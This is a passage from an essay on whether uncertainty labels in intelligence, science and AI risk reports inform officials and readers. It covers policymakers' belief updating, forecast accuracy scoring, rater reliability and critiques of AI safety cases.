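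Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution in press releases reduces news coverage, as press officers may fear. Releases with a caveat or similar statement were more likely to get into the news (66% against 52%), although the randomised groups didn't differ significantly. But about four in five stories based on those releases left the caveat out.

### How officials change their beliefs

Suppose an official expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a new study puts the effect at 4. How far the official should move depends on how precise the study is. In the standard model,

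new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate),

where *k* = *v*/(*v* + *s*). Here *v* is the variance of the official's own belief, which is larger the less sure they are, and *s* is the variance of the study's result. If *v* is 1 and the study is precise, with *s* = 0.25, then *k* is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 3.6 points. If the study is imprecise, with *s* = 4, then *k* is 0.2 and the new estimate should be only 2.4.

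In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville compared real people with this model. They recruited 400 participants, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw study results with randomly chosen estimates and margins of error, and then assigned probabilities again.

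Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and they didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the model's estimate. Participants were also overconfident, giving 95% ranges that were 31% narrower than they should have been. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the three groups didn't differ significantly in how biased they were.

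This is some of the best evidence that officials can underuse uncertainty labels even when they see them. The participants had shown an interest in evaluation, so other officials might do worse. Most of the questions about bias used hypothetical studies of school programmes, and it isn't obvious what "good news" would be in a report on AI risk. A minister who hopes to attract AI companies might respond more to reassuring results, and one who campaigned on AI safety more to alarming ones.

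Participants took more account of precision when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. Writers on AI risk could easily give that number too, as in "4 of 77 novices finished all three tasks". But sample size covers only one kind of uncertainty, since even a thousand runs of one prompt show little about other prompts.

Officials often read a short policy brief instead of the research itself. In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues tested a brief summarising a systematic review of agricultural programmes in a randomised experiment in 2012. According to a post by IDS (2012), the British development institute that took part, the researchers wanted to know whether adding an opinion piece would make a brief more or less influential, and whether it mattered if a well-known person had signed it. They used the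 name of the institute's director, Lawrence Haddad.

*What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the study, found that the brief helped some readers form an opinion, but found no evidence that it changed the beliefs people already had. The researchers emailed about 75,000 people, according to the World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs*. The readers were an unusual group, described by Research to Action as just over 800 highly educated volunteers with an interest in the topic.

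Every version of the brief drew on the same review, so the experiment tested the effect of adding opinion and authority, not of marking uncertainty. If its main result applies to AI, a brief would most influence officials who haven't yet made up their minds. They would also be the least likely to know enough to correct an overstated claim.

### Would you approve this rescue?

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They surveyed 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers at about the rank of colonel. In one fictional scenario, the terrorist group ISIS is holding three aid workers, and special forces have planned a raid. Officials read the analysts' judgements either in words or in numbers:

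| Judgement | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected compound | likely | 65% |
| If they are there, the raid will bring them out alive | very likely | 80% |
| ISIS will wound or kill soldiers | even chance | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | unlikely | 35% |

Of the 199 officials who considered only this scenario, those who saw numbers supported the raid less (4.52 versus 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and were keener to wait for more information (4.11 versus 3.14).

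The results from the other 208 officials were weaker. They considered three scenarios (the hostage rescue, a drone strike and help for local security forces), each in an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Overall, numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting. The effect was significant in only one of the nine versions, the neutral hostage rescue in the table. A single significant result out of nine could easily be due to chance, but finding it in both groups of officials makes it more credible. Among members of the public, numbers reduced support more consistently.

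Friedman and colleagues don't know why numbers made people more cautious. One possibility is that numbers make the judgements easier to combine. The chance of bringing the hostages out is 65% of 80%, or 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely".

Another possible explanation is that the words and numbers conveyed different probabilities. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically took "likely" to mean 69%, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. Someone who read the words that way would put the chance of a successful rescue at about 59% and the chance of harming civilians at 16%, so the raid would look better than in the numerical version. In the IPCC experiments described earlier, though, people took "unlikely" to mean about 33%, which would make the risk to civilians nearly the same in both versions. The officials might therefore have been reacting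 to the format, to the probabilities they inferred, or to both.

Greater caution isn't always better, since the hostages might die during a delay. It could also make AI policy either stricter or looser. If numbers make officials less willing to support whatever action someone proposes, they could make one official less willing to approve a powerful model and another less willing to ban it.

Both versions included the same warning that the judgements were subjective and the information incomplete, so the experiment didn't test confidence labels. It also measured only what officials said about an invented case, which doesn't show what they would do in a real one.

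Officials who made their own estimates in numbers were less accurate, on average, than those who used words. The 208 officials answered questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and their average error score was 14% worse. Among the better half of the estimators, the two groups did not differ significantly.

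Labels can also affect what members of the public say they would do. Holst and colleagues found in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* that describing the uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves from COVID-19. An official deciding on a precaution would also have to weigh other people's interests.

### The CIA's "low confidence"

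In January 2025 the CIA announced a new judgement on where COVID-19 came from. According to CBS News, a spokesperson said the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin is "more likely than a natural origin". The spokesperson added that both origins remained plausible.

This statement puts a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which ICD 203 forbids analysts to do in their reports. "More likely" is also imprecise. If those are the only two possible origins, it could mean 51% or 95%.

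Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA based its judgement on fresh analysis of existing intelligence, and that low confidence suggests the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". For years the agency had said that it couldn't reach a conclusion. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, William Burns, the CIA's director under President Biden, then asked analysts to make a clear determination. The judgement therefore reflected a decision to pick a side as well as a reading of the evidence.

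Headline writers treated the label differently. KSL's headline gave the likelihood but left the low confidence for the article. WCCB Charlotte's headline, which begins *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, mentions "low confidence in its own finding" but changes "more likely" to "most likely", which many readers would take to be stronger. The Daily Mail left out both the likelihood and the low confidence, announcing that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Fact-checkers at Science Feedback concluded that this misrepresented the assessment.

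These three headlines show that journalists could drop the label entirely, but not how often they did. The agency might have made the label harder to drop by writing something like: "We have no new evidence about the origin of COVID-19. After reviewing the existing evidence, we think a laboratory origin is somewhat more likely than a natural one. We have low confidence in this judgement, and new information could easily reverse it." A newspaper could still have printed the same headline, but its first paragraph would have been more likely to include the caveat.

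The label's effect on officials is harder to determine. John Ratcliffe, President Trump's new CIA director, ordered the assessment's release two days after he was sworn in, even though its judgement was labelled low confidence. This doesn't show that he ignored the label, because it can be reasonable to publish an uncertain judgement with its uncertainty stated. Showing that the label mattered would require a decision that officials would have made differently if the judgement had carried high confidence, and no such decision is publicly documented.

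### Has an AI assessment changed a law?

Officials cite research on AI risk. Congressman Scott Perry, for example, cited Palisade Research's work at a hearing. His remark shows that he knew about the research, but not that it changed his mind. He may already have been worried about AI and looked for evidence to support his view.

Citation counts can overstate or understate a report's influence on policy. A government might cite the *International AI Safety Report* in support of a law it had already drafted. Another might drop a plan to weaken its safety rules because of the report but never cite it.

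Better evidence would come from comparing drafts of a law written before and after a report came out. If a new clause closely followed something specific in the report, and officials who had opposed it said independently that the report had persuaded them, the report's influence would be the most likely explanation. No published study appears to have done this for the *International AI Safety Report* or the UN panel's assessment. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets the panel's findings reach decision-makers, but that doesn't show that anyone has acted on them.

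The situation is similar inside companies. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't establish whether the company had used it to make a decision. There is more evidence about beliefs. Some of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed changed their forecasts after learning the result of the trial with novices. But everyone surveyed learned the same result, so the survey shows the effect of the evidence, not the effect of labelling it.

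To tell whether an assessment's uncertainty labels helped, researchers would need to know what the same officials would have done with the same findings and different labels. Even a law that clearly followed from the assessment wouldn't show this. Researchers could borrow a design from a 2021 study by Hjort and colleagues, which Vivalt and Coville describe. Mayors received research on whether letters reminding people to pay their taxes work, along with templates for the letters, and the study tracked whether the mayors put the policy into practice. A similar study on AI could give every office the same finding and randomly vary whether it came with a probability, a confidence level or neither.

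Modest effects would be hard to detect in such a study, because there are few policymakers to recruit. Suppose researchers sent a finding about AI to all 535 voting members of the US Congress, included a confidence label for half of them, and recorded which offices asked for a briefing. If 20% asked without the label, the label would have to raise or lower that figure by about 10 percentage points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Effects on laws would be much harder to study than effects on briefing requests, because Congress as a whole either passes a bill or doesn't, and nobody can observe what it would have done with a different label.

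## Do the labels carry information, or only look rigorous?

No published study appears to show that an uncertainty label changed a policy decision, but labels could still be valuable if they help readers tell strong claims from weak ones. A label like "80% likely" looks rigorous whether or not it does that. Researchers can test whether claims that writers mark as more certain prove true more often, whether independent raters agree on how well a report marks its claims, and whether labels make a text seem more credible without improving it.

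### Scoring a confidence tag

Suppose a writer labels ten claims 90% likely, and six prove true. The Brier score, used earlier for a single forecast, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81, so the average is 0.33. Labeling every claim 60% would have scored 0.24. The writer also did worse than someone who labeled every claim 50%, which requires no knowledge of the subject and scores 0.25.

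Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If the real chance is *p* and the writer states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The writer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. In the example, the score is 0.24 plus an overconfidence penalty of 0.3², or 0.09.

A writer who tagged all ten claims at 60% would avoid the penalty, but the tags wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Now suppose the writer gives 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 40% to the other five, of which two are true. The score falls to 0.20. *How to measure metacognition* sets out the standard way to split the score:

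Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration penalty − resolution.

*Resolution* measures how well the tags sort true claims from false ones. Here the sum is 0.24 + 0 − 0.04. If every claim gets the same tag, the resolution is always zero, however well the writer chose that tag.

Some intelligence analysts object to scoring forecasts at all. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, quotes the argument that when a forecast event doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the forecast was accurate. That is true of a single forecast, but a thousand can be checked together, because about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance should happen if the forecasts are accurate. The objection is stronger for warnings, since an official who heeds a warning may prevent the event. Writers on AI risk can partly avoid the problem by stating a condition, as in "20% if developers add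 no new safeguards", though nobody can score that forecast if developers do add some.

### Forecasts by Canadian analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The finished reports used phrases such as "very unlikely", but internal versions also recorded a number, such as 1 in 10. Two experts from outside the division checked the outcomes.

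The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. Giving every forecast the same probability, equal to how often such events happened overall, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' calibration penalty was 0.016 and their resolution was 0.182, so their labels were very informative. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

The analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts look fairly safe, such as one that neither of two countries was likely to decide on an offensive war within six months. But they did well even on the forecasts that experts rated as harder. Their discrimination score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for the harder forecasts and 0.97 for the easier ones.

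Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out many forecasts. About 16% contained words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a number, and about 20% of the rest had unclear outcomes. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% worsened the score to 0.097, which is still good. Barnes ran the division that made the forecasts, so it helps that outsiders judged the outcomes.

The government officials who received the reports didn't see the numbers. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found a "substantial cost to accuracy" when readers rely on their own interpretations of the words. An accurate label can therefore lose much of its value if readers interpret it differently from the writer.

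### Officials who were too sure

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found severe overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, including one that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

| Officials' label | Share of statements that were true |
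|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "almost certain" | 68% |
| "remote chance" | 12% |

Statements with more certain labels were true more often, so the labels carried information. But the officials were so overconfident that their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Almost all (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

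They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A survey that asks only how likely an AI catastrophe is might get inflated answers for the same reason.

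These were quick answers to 30 or 40 questions, whereas the Canadian analysts were specialists who consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. The groups differed in many other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show which differences mattered, but it does show that readers can't safely apply one correction to everybody. Friedman advises treating "likely" as closer to 60% than to 90%. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, so their forecasts needed the opposite correction. When Mandel and Barnes raised forecasts of 75% to 90%, raised those of 90% to 100%, and so on, the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the changes to fit those same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

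Researchers can also be too hopeful about their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that trial leaders gave their main result an average 59.6% chance of success, but only 43.3% of the trials succeeded. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, and 13.4% did. Their Brier score on the main result was 0.25, no better than always guessing 50%. Their discrimination was a respectable 0.77, so they had some idea which trials would succeed, but they expected too many successes. An AI developer predicting how well its own safeguards will work could easily make the same mistake.

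### Forecasts of AI progress

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people made forecasts, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. As yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

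These four surprises are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong on all four. The participants also expected too much progress on climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

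The institute also runs a three-year survey of a panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median therefore doesn't show how widely the experts' views differed, and scoring it wouldn't show how well any one expert had done.

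Some of the panel's questions cover several dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a famous type of mathematical problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Several dates help separate mistakes about when something will happen from mistakes about whether it will. If an event happens before the first deadline, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by that date and a 60% chance by the last gets a Brier score of 0.81 for the first date and 0.16 for the last.

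In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Both they and the superforecasters put more weight on such outcomes than they had nine months earlier. Good forecasters revise their forecasts in response to evidence, but forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably learning too slowly.

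In the 2022 tournament, these scores didn't show whom to believe about catastrophe, because the correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. They may be more relevant to timing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on tests. But two people can expect the same test results and disagree about what the results mean. A good record of forecasting test results is therefore a much weaker reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of extinction than to trust their next forecast of test results.

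### Do raters agree?

Many judgements in reports on AI risk will never get a Brier score, so reviewers have to assess the reasoning instead. ODNI does this for American intelligence reports with a scale based on ICD 203. Raters grade each report on the directive's nine tradecraft standards, most of them from "poor" to "excellent".

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind this system: that different people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. They tested the first two in a pair of experiments in which postgraduate students rated reports on invented problems, using an eight-standard version of the scale.

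In the first experiment, 41 students had half an hour to study the scale, and three of them rated each report. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. A value below 0.40 counts as poor, and 0.60 or more as good. Agreement was 0.29, or about zero with another method of combining the marks. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on ratings for a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the correlation between their scores and those of more experienced assessors rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

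This is weaker evidence for training than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals for agreement run from −0.33 to 0.65 and from −0.10 to 0.89, so they mostly overlap. For the second experiment, Marcoci and colleagues picked the 13 reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, and agreement on some of those would probably have risen without training. The students who practised together also rated the same report, so they may have learned to agree with one another without getting closer to what the directive means. The improvement came mainly from four standards, including the one on expressing uncertainty but not the one on separating information from judgements.

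Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) ran a stronger test in *Better Together*. After two hours of training, 15 people with experience marking essays each rated the same 64 reports.

| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness offsets another's generosity. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, a standard formula predicts that the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the actual figures. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. Dropping the standard on charts and other visual material raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters did.

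Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the raters share. Fifteen people who are equally impressed by neat formatting will agree closely and still be wrong about the reasoning. Neither study tested the third assumption, that higher-rated reports contain more accurate judgements. In Policy Options, Mandel contrasts holding analysts accountable for their process, as ICD 203 does, with holding them accountable for results, as scoring forecasts does. An agency could do both and check whether the two sets of scores correlate.

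In a blog post, van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, criticises the scale's design. Some standards cover several things, such as describing both sources and methods, while others overlap. The guidance doesn't specify whether to add up the marks. If they are added, a report with hopeless logic could score zero on that standard and still get 21 out of 24, because eight of the standards carry up to three points each. Multiplying the marks would give that report zero, but would do the same to an excellent report without any charts. Van Gelder suggests that for some purposes it would be more efficient to start with full marks and subtract points for each problem found.

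Labels in AI research probably have similar problems. IPCC authors use their own confidence terms inconsistently despite official guidance, and Google DeepMind's reviewers disagreed with the company about what counted as "threat modelling". Navaie's scores for AI safety papers came mostly from one person, and the results for single raters suggest that this is risky. A developer could easily check its labels by asking three outsiders to label the main claims in a risk report without seeing the company's.

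### Credit for headings

One rater in the 2019 study complained that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the report did it badly. Another objected that a report could get "fair" for giving a probability with no explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. Van Gelder points out that a tired rater can easily check whether a report has separated its assumptions from its information, but must think much harder to check whether it has identified the right assumptions.

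These are complaints rather than measurements, but experiments described earlier give them some support. People trusted the same figures on eye protection more when the evidence was labelled "high" than when it was labelled "low", and they couldn't check the rating. Longer explanations from AI models made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

Researchers could test the labels directly by adding headings such as "Evidence", "Assumptions" and "Confidence" to a weak report on AI risk without changing its argument. If readers then trusted its conclusions more, the labels would be making the report seem more credible than it is. Researchers should also try this with a strong report, because labels that raised trust only in strong reports would help readers tell them from weak ones.

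### False precision and blanket disclaimers

A number can make a writer seem to know more than they do. Someone might estimate the chance of an AI disaster by multiplying four guesses of 50%, 60%, 70% and 35%. The answer, 7.35%, looks carefully measured. But if each guess could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, the answer could be anything from 3% to 15%.

Researchers could test whether readers take the decimals as a sign of expertise by showing them the same argument ending in "7.35%", "about 7%" or "3–15%" and asking how much the writer seems to know. They should also ask how far off the estimate might be, because a reader who thinks the writer is an expert but still expects a large error hasn't been badly misled.

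Researchers can test separately whether extra digits carry information by rounding the forecasts and seeing whether the scores get worse. *Value of Precision* reports such a test on several hundred thousand geopolitical forecasts. Replacing the numbers with broad verbal categories lost meaningful information, and lost more when the forecasters had more skill, experience and training. An exact percentage is therefore not automatically false precision. But the test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, which someone making a single estimate for 2100 can't supply.

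A precise figure can also measure something other than what readers assume, and rounding it doesn't fix that. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the expert panel, after a critic explained a problem with how it had presented one survey result. The question had asked people to predict how others would judge AI progress, not how likely that progress was.

A blanket disclaimer such as "Everything here is uncertain and may be wrong" applies equally to every claim, so it can't help a reader decide which ones to trust. It might still make readers doubt the whole text, or make them believe it more because the writer seems honest. An experiment could give readers an essay containing a well-supported claim and a weak one, with no disclaimer, a blanket disclaimer, or a specific warning about the weak claim. A good disclaimer would reduce trust in the weak claim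 more than in the well-supported one, and a blanket disclaimer that raised trust in both would be worse than none.

### Paper safety

Safety cases raise the same concern on a larger scale. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises, rubber-stamping the argument that a system is safe. It connects this with a criticism by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This seems plausible, since an employee asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, and a diagram with every box filled in looks finished even if some boxes contain very little.

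Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers are supposed to start the case early in development, identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its design as well as on passing tests. They argue that much of the work on AI safety cases starts too late and concentrates on showing that testers found nothing dangerous before release. They also criticise a published AI example that puts evidence directly beneath a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

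The reply is fair, since people can misuse any method. But it isn't a full defence of safety cases unless AI companies can do them well under commercial pressure and outsiders can tell when they have. Feakins and colleagues illustrate good practice with a worked example but give no data on how often companies achieve it.

One tool they describe, the *hazard log*, could help outsiders check whether a safety case influenced a developer's work. It is a running record of the dangers a team has identified, and teams can link it to the actions they took. The safety case probably influenced the work if the log shows that the developer changed its training methods or delayed a release because of a hazard, but probably didn't if every entry dates from the week before release.

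### Does labelling improve the writer's thinking?

Labels could help writers even if readers ignored them. A writer who has to choose between 60% and 80%, or decide whether a sentence is an observation or an assumption, may notice a gap in the argument. Mandel reports in Policy Options that the numbers in their internal reports helped the Canadian analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts who didn't record numbers.

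Switching from words to numbers doesn't seem to be enough. Friedman randomly assigned some officials to use verbal terms, and they were clearly overconfident too. In the earlier survey that included the hostage rescue, officials who answered in percentages were less accurate on average than those who used words.

Feedback has better evidence behind it. Friedman gave a random group of officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they were more cautious. This was a real improvement, although they would still have done better by answering 50% every time. The survey followed immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

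*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a forecasting tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts. Training in probability predicted accuracy, and so did working in a team that shared information and discussed its reasons. Labelling also requires writers to set out their reasons, but the teams may have been more accurate because members challenged each other's reasons, and a writer working alone doesn't get that challenge.

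Rules meant to improve judgement could also make it worse. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that intelligence agencies relied on respected insiders' common sense when they adopted their standards, without systematically testing them, and that some current practices may reduce the quality of analysis. Constant warnings against overconfidence could make good analysts too timid. The Canadian analysts were already underconfident, and more so on the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. If labelling made writers on AI risk hedge most on the most important questions, their reports would become less useful to officials on those questions.

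None of these studies compared people who labelled their claims with people who didn't, so they don't measure the benefit that defenders of labelling expect. Measuring it would be fairly easy with AI forecasts, because many questions about new models have answers within a year. Researchers could ask a random half of forecasters to list their evidence, assumptions and confidence before giving a probability, and then compare the two groups' Brier scores. They could also have several raters judge everyone's written reasoning with the labels removed, so that the labels themselves didn't raise the ratings.
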